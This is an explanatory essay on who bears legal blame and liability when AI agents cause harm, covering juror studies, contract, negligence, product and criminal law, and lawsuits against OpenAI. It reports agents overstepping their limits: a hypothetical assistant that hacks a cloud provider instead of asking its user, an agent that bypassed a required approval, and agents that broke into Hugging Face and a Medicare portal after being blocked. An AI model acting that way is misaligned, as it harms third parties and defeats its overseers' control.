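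An AI system can't legally be at fault, so a jury can't leave the blame with it. Nguyen and colleagues tested how jurors reassign that blame, using 199 mock jurors in the US. Each juror judged two of four invented cases, dividing the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. In one case, an AI system deletes a business's data. Of the 190 jurors whose answers to both cases passed the checks, 69 (36%) put some fault on the AI in at least one case. The researchers then told all the jurors that the AI could not be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

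Three jurors who began with identical answers show how differently people handled this.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share to the company. Juror B removed the AI's share and scaled up the others in proportion, so the company's share became 40 ÷ 85, or 47%. Juror C reduced the company's share and increased the shares of the user and the victim.

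In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), some of its share of the blame went to the user or the victim. But many of those jurors had only scaled up the other parties' shares, as Juror B did. In 26 of 95 answers (27%), the user or the victim received more than scaling up would explain. The 73% is a sign of unfairness only if the company should answer for everything its AI does, as an employer does for an employee's wrongs at work. The 27% is better evidence that companies benefit, though it comes from a small number of answers by people who never had to deliberate with other jurors.

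Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between blaming the AI and thinking that AI systems have minds. The share of fault jurors gave the AI had a correlation of 0.12 with how much planning and self-control they saw in the AI systems they used, and 0.11 with how much they thought those systems could feel. Reminding jurors that a model is only software might therefore do little to change how they assign blame.

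### Are these judgements right?

A survey of whom people blame can't show whether the blame is deserved. To judge that the blame at Three Mile Island was misplaced, Elish had to look separately at what the staff knew and could control.

Experiments can still expose judgements that are hard to defend. Carro and Lagnado gave another group the story in which the user asks only for money, but described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell from about 50 to 28, even though she had done the same thing and participants could blame everyone as much as they liked. An operator could apparently look less blameworthy just by describing her agent in more detail.

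## Who pays for the damage under current law?

An operator who looks less to blame may still have to pay. When the shop's refund agent costs a customer money, she can't collect from the agent, so either the shop, the developer or an insurer compensates her, or she bears the loss herself. Who pays depends on the legal rule she relies on, and the shop's intentions matter under only some rules.

Liability rules matter a lot in the US because the Trump administration wants to use liability for much of what AI safety regulation would otherwise do. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. She also reports that few precedents establish who owes damages for what an agent does, or how careful AI companies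 have to be.

### The agent as an instrument

The rule closest to the operator-intent account comes from agency law, which governs people who act for others. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it and can't itself be an agent in the legal sense.

Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, points out that companies are at a disadvantage because the law doesn't treat an AI agent as a person. An employer might escape liability when a driver borrows the van for a weekend trip, but an operator can't escape it by arguing that its AI agent was likewise acting for its own purposes.

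The Restatement also covers malfunctions that neither the designer nor the user expected, with the same consequences for the user as if any other instrument had malfunctioned. Dickinson Wright overstates the user's liability in summing up the law as "if you use the tool, you own what the tool does". The woman whose hired van lost its brakes was using a tool, and she wasn't liable. The instrument rule determines whose conduct a court examines, and the injured person still has to show that there was something wrong with that conduct.

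The rule is strongest in contract law. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used to start an action or respond to a message without human review. Two of these programs can make a binding contract even if no human knew what they were doing. According to the Act's official commentary, the person who uses an electronic agent is generally responsible for the results because the agent is a tool with no will of its own.

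This is nearly the operator-intent account, but it requires very little intent. According to the commentary, the intention required for a contract comes from programming and using the machine, even if nobody wanted the particular deal.

Suppose the shop also has a purchasing agent, which orders 400 lamps when the shop needed 40. The shop can't cancel just by proving that nobody there wanted 400. The supplier saw only the order, and suppliers couldn't rely on an agent's order if the buyer's private intentions could undo it. A supplier who knew that the order was a mistake would be in a weaker position, which was the issue in *Quoine*.

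The 1999 commentary says that programs might one day act autonomously, not just automatically, and leaves it to the courts to adapt. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the difficulty that has since arisen. It draws on discussions among more than 20 members of the country's legal community. The paper suggests that when an agent follows its instructions, a court can "look through" it to the person who gave them. When the agent departs from its instructions, there may be no human intention behind the act for the court to find. The group briefly considered treating operators as having authorised whatever their agents do, but chose to concentrate on contracts and negligence.

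### Moffatt v Air Canada

In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot how the airline's discount for bereaved travellers worked. The chatbot told him he could book at full price and claim the discount within 90 days. This was wrong, and Air Canada refused to pay. Moffatt took the airline to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia.

Air Canada argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own words, according to The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. In 2024 it awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

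Nobody at Air Canada had meant to mislead Moffatt, but he didn't have to prove intent. He won his claim for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

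Air Canada had to pay because it had been careless with its chatbot and Moffatt had trusted what the chatbot told him, not merely because the chatbot was its tool.

Dickinson Wright expects US courts to reach the same result. That seems likely when a company's own chatbot misinforms one of its customers, though a decision by a small claims tribunal doesn't bind other courts even in Canada. The case is less relevant when an agent harms a stranger, because she hasn't relied on anything the company told her.

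### California's AB 316

California's legislature has ruled out an argument much like Air Canada's. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies when someone sues a person or company that developed, modified or used an AI system over harm the system allegedly caused. The defendant can't use the defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The statute leaves the defendant's other defences in place, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If the refund agent's email led a bank to freeze a Californian customer's account, the shop couldn't defend itself by saying the agent had decided to send it. The shop could still try to show that the bank would have frozen the account anyway because of an earlier report. It could also argue that it had no reason to expect such an email, or that most of the fault was the developer's.

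The customer also has to prove her claim in the usual way, because AB 316 doesn't create a new one. If the shop was careful and she has no other ground for suing it, she may recover nothing.

Courts may struggle to separate the defence that California has removed from those it has kept. A shop that says "we couldn't have foreseen this, because the agent thought of it by itself" is using the agent's autonomy as evidence that the harm was unforeseeable. A sensible reading of the law would let the shop explain why it had no warning of this kind of harm, but would not let it rely on the fact that no human chose the email.

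### An agent breaks into a server

IMDA's paper discusses a hypothetical case in which it is hard to say who should pay. Alice uses a personal assistant agent that Company Y sells to the public. She gives it a link to a document, stored with cloud provider Z, that contains her phone number and credit card details. Each time she gives the agent a task, she tells it to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact.

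One day, Alice tells her agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is unexpectedly down for maintenance, so the agent can't open the document, and it hacks into Z's servers. The hack causes Z further downtime and financial loss and makes other customers' documents public. Criminals use some of the leaked data for identity theft. In its written reasoning, the agent classified the hack as a high-impact action that it would normally check with Alice, but noted that she was asleep and the class might soon be full.

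Z and the people whose data leaked want compensation. Any contracts between the developer, Company Y and Alice don't help them, because they aren't parties to those contracts. Their main claim is negligence.

The victims must first show that the defendant owed them a **duty of care**. In Singapore, this requires both foreseeable harm and "proximity", a close enough relationship between the two sides. Company Y was arguably in the best position to restrain the agent, but it had never dealt with the people whose documents leaked. If it owed them a duty, it might owe one to everybody in the world. On the other hand, Y sells its agent to the general public, and people already expect software companies to fix security weaknesses. Some members of the group thought that the companies with the most control over an agent should have its potential victims in mind, which would be a reason to find a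 duty.

Claimants must then show breach, meaning that the defendant was less careful than a reasonable person or company would have been in its position. The group began by looking at what each party controlled.

| Party | What it might reasonably have done |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and disclose how often it fails to |
| Provider of the browser tool | Block sites known to be harmful, though its tool worked correctly |
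| Company Y | Test the agent for unsafe behaviour, let users approve actions, and disclose the remaining risks |
| Alice | Tell the agent to ask first, which she did, and perhaps watch it work |
| Z | Keep up industry-standard security, which it did, and perhaps block agents |

The group suggested judging Alice as a "reasonable non-technical user". By that standard, she seems to have done enough, because watching the agent would have meant staying up until midnight, when she could have booked the class herself.

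Company Y has a weaker answer. It warned in its terms that the agent "may sometimes take unexpected actions". A warning can count as part of taking care, but this one was too general for Alice to act on.

Even so, a safeguard can fail without anyone being careless. One member described a real agent that had fixed a bug and needed approval from the company's head of engineering to release the fix. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way round the approval step. To win, Z would have to show that a reasonable company would have had better safeguards, and few settled standards exist for judging that.

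Claimants must also show that the breach caused their loss. Suppose Company Y argued that Alice had worded her instruction badly. The agent's written reasoning suggests that better wording wouldn't have helped, because the agent understood the instruction and set it aside. But a model's written reasoning is unreliable evidence, so a court should be cautious about relying on it for either side.

Company Y and the developer hold most of the other evidence. Some members thought it nearly impossible for a claimant to identify what had gone wrong inside a trained model. Others replied that courts often deal with difficult evidence and can divide fault among several parties.

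**Remoteness.** Finally, as in *Stout*, the type of harm must have been foreseeable, but the exact way it happened need not have been. In the paper's example, a company that runs a trading agent may not foresee that the agent will steal from other users' accounts, but it can foresee that the agent may cause financial losses, and that could be enough.

If the harm to Z is described broadly as "financial loss", it was easy to foresee. But the group thought Company Y could argue that a cyberattack was an abnormal escalation for an assistant that books classes. The outcome depends on whether the court describes the harm as "financial loss" or "loss from a cyberattack", and the law gives no precise test for choosing between them. Some members argued that unexpected actions are foreseeable because everyone already knows agents behave in unexpected ways. But if a court accepted that argument without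 limiting it to some type of harm, remoteness would no longer limit liability.

IMDA published the paper in May 2026, before the public knew about the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal. A company in Y's position would now find it much harder to persuade a judge that nobody could expect an agent to break into a server when it met an obstacle.

### If everyone was careful

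The group accepted that all the parties in its example might have taken reasonable care. If they did, the negligence claim fails, and Z and the identity theft victims bear their own losses. The paper makes no recommendation about this but considers several forms of strict liability.

One option is to make a defined group, such as the model developer, the system provider and the deployer, liable to the victim. The victim could sue any of them for the full loss, and they would divide the cost among themselves afterwards. If Z had lost $100,000, it could collect the whole amount from Company Y, which might then sue the developer for $60,000. The companies would still argue about who trained what, but Z wouldn't have to wait for that dispute to end or pay for it.

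A variant would name one party to pay first, because it can afford to or because it is closest to the victim. Lawmakers could also narrow strict liability by capping the amount owed, restricting it to high-risk uses or to sales to consumers, or limiting it to parties within one or two steps of the agent. Or they could still require fault but presume it in some circumstances, so that the company would have to prove it had been careful.

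Several members objected that strict liability would treat a company that tested its agent exactly like one that didn't. The Business Times, in an article by a senior official at Singapore's government technology agency, goes further and argues that companies would lose their incentive to test properly. But a company that must pay for every accident still has a reason to test, because it saves money whenever testing prevents one, even if a court wouldn't take the testing into account. The objection is stronger for users like Alice, who would have less reason to be careful if somebody else always paid.

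Members also disagreed about whether agents are dangerous enough for strict liability. Some saw a useful analogy in *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 English case in which water from a reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The reservoir's owner had to pay even though he had not been careless. Others were wary of calling an agent a dangerous thing. Most of the group thought courts could deal with many agent cases under existing law, but that claimants would face serious practical difficulties.

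### When the developer pays

Product liability lets an injured person sue the maker of a defective product, even if somebody else was using it. She doesn't always have to prove that the maker was careless, but in many US states, proving that a design was defective involves similar questions, such as whether a safer design was available.

In the US, an injured person who sues under product liability law first has to persuade a court that the software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida allowed a claim against the developer of a chatbot that had allegedly contributed to a child's suicide. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court ruled that the app could be a product and that the claims were about its design, not the ideas it expressed. The ruling only let the case continue, so it doesn't establish that the chatbot was defective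 or caused the death.

Victims' families and survivors have sued OpenAI over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked a federal court in October to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a product and that a chatbot isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime. The claimants amended their suits, and on 25 November OpenAI was again asking for dismissal, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

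Agents may be easier than chatbots to treat as products. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the developer can hardly call the deletion the expression of an idea. But many US courts don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses, so the customer whose bank froze her account would probably have to sue on other grounds.

A supplier can also be liable because of the work its system does. Under the Restatement, the company that supplies a program can be an agent, even though the program itself can't. Dickinson Wright describes *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that the supplier of an AI hiring system had acted as the employer's "agent" and was liable for discrimination.

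The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

The Directive also addresses the evidence problem that troubled IMDA's group. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company may then try to prove otherwise.

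However, the Directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data they don't use for work. Financial loss or a breach of privacy isn't enough on its own. If Alice's agent had broken into a server in Europe, Z could not claim because it is a company. The people whose documents leaked would probably fail too, because they lost money and privacy but still had their documents. Alice would have a much better claim if an agent wiped her family photographs.

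Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, so claimants will sue under national statutes, which can differ in places. For example, a developer can normally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but the Directive lets member states restrict this defence within limits. A developer whose model behaves in a way no one had ever seen might therefore have to pay in one country but not in another.

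The Directive mainly covers manufacturers, so it does little to help someone sue a careless operator. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A customer who sues a European shop over its agent's email therefore depends on ordinary national rules about fault.

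### How contracts move the loss

Even when the law makes a developer liable, the developer may pass the cost to the operator by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that a major AI provider, which it doesn't name, has updated its commercial terms so that a business customer is "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake.

The shop's customer can still sue the provider despite that clause, because she never agreed to it. The clause affects how the shop and the provider divide the loss after she has been paid. Suppose a court awards her $40,000 and finds the shop 25% at fault and the provider 75%. If she collects everything from the shop, the shop could normally recover $30,000 from the provider. Under the clause, it might have to bear the full $40,000.

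The provider has a reasonable argument for a clause like this. It can't see what each customer uses the model for, whereas the shop chose to give the agent an email account that could reach a bank. But only the provider can change the model's underlying behavior, and the word "solely" doesn't reflect that. A large bank may be able to negotiate different terms, while a small shop will probably have to accept them or do without the model.

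IMDA's group worried that if every company in the chain disclaims responsibility, the user bears the loss, despite usually knowing least about the risk. Company Y's terms, for instance, made Alice responsible for whatever its agent did. Some laws, including Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act, limit such terms. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, a proposed US law, lists a section on "unconscionable liability limitations" in its table of contents.

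Contracts can also reduce the loss the parties have to share. IMDA gives the example of a company whose agent buys goods all week while staff check the purchases only once a week. The company could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within seven days. With such a right, the shop could have sent back the 360 lamps it didn't need.

### Florida's suit and the proposals in Congress

State governments can also sue, without waiting for an injured customer to come forward. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to bring a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* reports the allegation that the company knowingly released an unsafe product that facilitates self-harm and violence.

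The case later widened to include agents. On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction (WLRN, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026). *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that he cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems had broken into other organisations' servers, sometimes without the company's knowledge. The injunction would bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, from advertising ChatGPT as safe or reliable, and from offering it to minors in Florida.

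OpenAI has said that ChatGPT "is not responsible" for the Florida State shooting and that the company wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright still described the injunction as something Florida was requesting. By then, eight more state attorneys general had sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes their allegation that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk.

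An injunction could prevent future harm, but it wouldn't compensate anyone whose server an agent had already broken into. The claims about advertising also depend on what OpenAI told the public, so the states may not have to establish who is responsible for each of an agent's actions.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices. An FTC official confirmed in late September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official, told a panel in Washington that such a case would focus on the company's conduct rather than the model, according to Keith (2026), in *Panel*.

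On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties, such as Z, to sue AI developers. Third parties have no contract with the developer and may struggle to prove that it owed them a duty. Trahan's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, calls the text a discussion draft, so it is at an earlier stage than a bill before Congress.

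The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would class AI systems as products. This would settle OpenAI's argument with the families in Florida on that point. The bill also covers deployers, who could be liable if they substantially altered or misused a system, according to the UIC Law Library.

Neither proposal is law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported in mid-October that Congress had not yet passed a federal AI law and would not sit again until after the November elections. State legislatures are considering their own rules, and MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* finds that these differ widely. Some bills would make developers and deployers jointly liable, while others would protect companies that follow a recognised risk management framework.

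### Who pays under each rule

| Rule | Who pays | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|---|
| US electronic contracts | The operator whose agent made the deal | That there was a contract and the operator broke it, but not that anyone wanted that particular deal |
| Negligent misrepresentation, as in *Moffatt* | The company whose system gave the information | False information, lack of reasonable care, reasonable reliance and a loss |
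| Negligence | Whoever was careless, which may be the operator, the developer or both | Duty, breach, causation and a foreseeable type of harm |
| Negligence in California under AB 316 | The same people | The same things, but the defendant can't use the AI's autonomy as a defence |
| US product liability | The developer or seller | That the system is a product, and that a defect in it caused a kind of harm the law covers |
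| EU Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer, including a software developer | A defect, a covered kind of damage and a causal link, sometimes with the help of presumptions |
| Contract between provider and operator | Whichever of them the contract makes responsible | That the term covers the loss and is enforceable |

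## What if the offence requires intent?

Most serious crimes require a guilty mind as well as a harmful act, so a prosecutor usually has to prove what the accused person wanted or knew. A customer can recover money from a careless shop without proving intent. Criminal law is therefore the hardest test of the operator-intent account. When an AI agent breaks into a computer, the law does not treat the agent as having a mind, and the operator may not learn of the break-in until weeks later.

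An operator who didn't intend a break-in may still have committed a crime, although the account seems to imply otherwise. Criminal law recognises other guilty states of mind besides intent, and it has several old ways of convicting people for acts that someone else carried out.

### One break-in, four states of mind

Many US states base their definitions on the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962. It ranks four states of mind from most to least blameworthy: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

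Suppose a shop owner asks her AI purchasing agent to find out what a wholesaler charges other shops. The prices are behind a login. The agent finds an exposed password, logs in and copies the prices. Only the owner's state of mind during this break-in differs between the rows below.

| State of mind | Meaning | The owner's position |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | She wants it to happen | She told the agent to get past the login |
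| Knowledge | She is practically certain it will happen, whether or not she wants it | The agent had broken in each of the last 20 times a site refused it, and she changed nothing |
| Recklessness | She is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and takes it anyway | She had read that the agent sometimes breaks into sites that refuse it, but was in a hurry |
| Negligence | She is unaware of such a risk but should have noticed it | The warning was on the first page of the agent's documentation, which she never opened |

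For recklessness and negligence, the Code also requires a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. A shop may therefore be careless enough to owe damages without having committed a crime. If the agent had never done anything like this and nobody had published a warning, the owner wouldn't meet even the lowest of the Code's levels of culpability.

Knowledge is harder to separate from recklessness when an agent runs many times. If the owner knows that the agent breaks into one in every 1,000 sites it visits, and sends it to 5,000 sites a month, she can be practically certain of at least one break-in, though any particular visit will probably be harmless. Yet it would be odd to say she knowingly broke into whichever site it turns out to be. Similarly, a company that builds enough skyscrapers can be nearly certain that a worker will eventually die, but people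 don't usually accuse it of knowingly killing him. Recklessness seems to describe the owner better, and it leaves room to ask whether the risk was justified.

### Reaching the person behind the act

In *R v Michael*, an English case from 1840, a woman who wanted her baby dead gave his nurse a bottle of laudanum and told her it was medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, and her own young child later gave it to the baby. The judges held the mother guilty of murder, although neither the nurse nor the child knew what was in the bottle.

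This is the doctrine of innocent agency, under which someone who commits a crime through a person who isn't guilty of it is treated as having committed it herself. The doctrine fits an owner who tells her agent to break in, even if the agent uses a method she hadn't thought of, since the laudanum also reached the baby by a route his mother hadn't planned. The owner could probably be convicted without the doctrine, just as a burglar who uses a crowbar can be. But the doctrine still requires a guilty mind. If the mother had honestly believed the bottle contained medicine, she would not have been guilty of murder. An owner who asks her agent for prices is in much the same position if it breaks in to get them.

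The doctrine of wilful blindness covers people who avoid finding out. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court described two requirements: the person believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The company in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer whether its fryer infringed any patents but did not tell him about the copying.

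An owner meets both requirements if she strongly suspects that her agent gets its prices through break-ins and turns off its logs to avoid finding out. An owner who never reads the logs because she is busy meets neither. Wilful blindness substitutes for knowledge of a fact, and before the agent's first break-in there is no break-in to know about. The doctrine therefore works better for later break-ins.

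In some US states, a person who helps with one crime is also guilty of a further crime that was a natural and probable consequence of the first. A man who drives robbers to a bank may be convicted for a shooting inside it. The Model Penal Code leaves this rule out, and critics object that the rule lets courts convict people of serious crimes they only failed to foresee.

If an owner tells her agent to break into the wholesaler's system and it also breaks into the wholesaler's bank, the second break-in looks like a natural and probable consequence of the first. But a court would have to extend the rule to cover it, because the rule was made for human accomplices and an AI agent can't be guilty of the second crime. If the original task was lawful, as with refunds or medical statistics, the rule can't apply because there was no first crime.

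### What US hacking law requires

The main federal law against hacking in the US is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), an opinion from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sets out what a plaintiff must show under one of the CFAA's main provisions. The defendant must have intentionally accessed a computer, without authorization or beyond what was authorized, and obtained information from it. The computer must be "protected", which covers nearly anything online. Losses must total at least $5,000 within a year. All of these requirements except the one about losses also apply to prosecutions.

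"Without authorization" is mostly about whether a person was allowed in. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use. The US Supreme Court held that he hadn't violated the Act, because his bad motive didn't make the database off limits to him. In an earlier Ninth Circuit case that Smith discusses, Power Ventures was liable because it kept causing messages to go out on Facebook after Facebook told it by letter to stop.

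Unplanned break-ins by agents will often easily meet this part of the test. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal did so after the portal had blocked it, and Hugging Face had not invited anyone to run code on its production systems.

An offence that requires intent is much harder to prove. Someone who mistypes an address and lands in another person's account has not intentionally accessed it. Dickinson Wright notes that hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to establish against a company that did not know what its agent was doing.

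This problem remains when the accused is a company. US courts have allowed companies to be convicted of crimes since a 1909 Supreme Court decision, normally by attributing an employee's act and guilty mind to the employer. If somebody at OpenAI had told the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, a prosecutor could have attributed that person's intent to the company. An AI agent can't take the employee's place because it has no guilty mind to attribute.

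OpenAI did ask its agents to attack something, but the target was test software on its own machines. That was lawful, so OpenAI had no guilty intent that a prosecutor could argue transferred to the actual victim. Criminal law does transfer intent when a man shoots at one person and kills another. He is guilty of murder because his intent to kill the first person is applied to the second.

The CFAA sets lower standards for part of some offences. One provision covers a person who recklessly damages a computer, but only if they intentionally accessed it without authorization. Intent to access the computer is the element an operator can most easily deny when her agent has acted unexpectedly.

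### Amazon v Perplexity

In its ruling of 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit considered who "accesses" a website when an AI agent uses it. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, with an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers, and gets back instructions for navigating the site.

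Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that its AI products weren't welcome. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and California's computer-access law. In March, a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, an order meant to stop the conduct while the case continued.

Perplexity's defence was close to the operator-intent account. The company argued that the Assistant has "no 'intent' apart from what the user directs it to do", so any intent belonged to the user. Amazon replied that the Assistant acts autonomously and that Perplexity's servers direct it, so Perplexity should answer for the Assistant's actions.

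The three judges sided with Perplexity. Smith reasoned that the CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and that however advanced the Assistant is, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court then had to decide which person used it to gain access. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. They received screenshots and sent back instructions, which did not by itself amount to entering Amazon's computers. On these facts, the user accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help. The claim under California's law failed for the same reason, even though that law may define access more broadly.

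The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applies to civil suits under the CFAA as well, because the statute's words have to mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases. The judges worried that if Perplexity had broken the law, its customers might be guilty of helping it, just for letting software do their shopping. They cancelled the injunction and sent the case back. Amazon can still try to restrict agents through the terms its customers agree to.

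Smith wrote that the ruling did not create a new legal regime for AI agents, decide whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as tort, or rule out that a company might control an agent so closely that the company itself gains access.

The agents in this case were also doing what human users had asked, whereas OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face had no outside user. If whoever sets an agent to work is the one who accesses the computer, that would most obviously be OpenAI. But the judges ruled only on access and did not discuss intent, which a case against OpenAI would also depend on.

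This reasoning could leave no one liable when an agent goes beyond its user's instructions. In the hypothetical from Singapore, Alice asked her agent to book a class and it hacked into a cloud provider. Under the CFAA, Alice might be the person who "accessed" the provider's servers, but she didn't do so intentionally. The company that sold her the agent didn't intend the hack either, and could argue that Alice was the one who gained access.

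### Suing OpenAI under California's hacking law

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. LASST argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

The suit relies on California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, a criminal law that also allows civil claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly and without permission accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused someone or something to access them. LASST also accuses OpenAI of taking or using data and introducing a "computer contaminant".

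The words about causing access help LASST, because OpenAI set the agents to work even if it didn't direct them to Hugging Face. "Knowingly" is harder for LASST to prove. LASST relies on AB 316, California's ban on the defence that an AI acted autonomously, but it must still prove knowledge. OpenAI could say that it didn't know about the access until afterwards, without mentioning autonomy.

LASST does have some evidence that OpenAI knew of the risk. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports its claim that OpenAI disabled its cyber classifiers and then failed to supervise the agents carefully. If so, OpenAI knew it was running agents with fewer safeguards. That supports a claim of carelessness and perhaps recklessness, but it doesn't show that OpenAI knew about a break-in.

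LASST's right to sue may also be disputed. Hugging Face isn't a party to the lawsuit. LASST is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, and says it was harmed because it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the incident. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, LASST wants a court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other organisations' systems without permission, and to order changes to how the company develops AI.

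OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". On 9 November, Dickinson Wright wrote that the company was still fighting it and was pointing to its published technical report, its slower pace of development, and a model it had withheld for failing to meet its safety standards. Those steps may affect whether a court needs to order changes, but they came after July, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI knew at the time.

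California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since brought his own suit over the same incident. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports his claim that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its most powerful models. Myrow identifies the core questions as whether such an incident was foreseeable, whether OpenAI should have taken more precautions, and whether it obstructed his investigation. None of these questions requires proof that OpenAI wanted to break into anything.

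In his complaint, Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI says that it has briefed his office several times, that every major AI lab faces this problem, and that it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face incident. In a case that required recklessness, it would matter a great deal when OpenAI staff learned of the 80 incidents, because only those they knew about before July could show that they were aware of the risk. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand evidence from the other.

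### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill that would change what prosecutors must prove. According to MeriTalk, the bill has separate tests for operators and developers.

**Operators.** Parts of the CFAA would apply to an operator who knowingly runs an AI agent which "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. Nearly every operator knows she is running an agent, so the knowledge requirement excludes hardly anyone. It is not obvious whether the agent or the operator has to be reckless. An AI agent can't be reckless in the Model Penal Code's sense, because that means being aware of a risk and ignoring it. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), describing Hawley's plans before the announcement, refers to users' "reckless deployment", which suggests that the operator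 has to be reckless.

On that reading, the shop owner who had read about the break-ins and went ahead in a hurry would probably be guilty, though she probably isn't under the current CFAA. The owner who never opened the documentation would still not be guilty, because she wasn't aware of the risk. If courts instead asked whether the agent had behaved as a reckless person would, both owners could be guilty, and so could an operator who had taken every precaution.

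**Developers.** Under the bill, a developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. "Had reason to know" is a negligence standard, so the bill would set a lower bar for convicting developers than operators. The developer would also need to know only that the agent could hack. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing this about the agents in ExploitGym, because the test existed to measure how well they could hack. Its liability would then depend almost entirely on whether its safeguards were reasonable.

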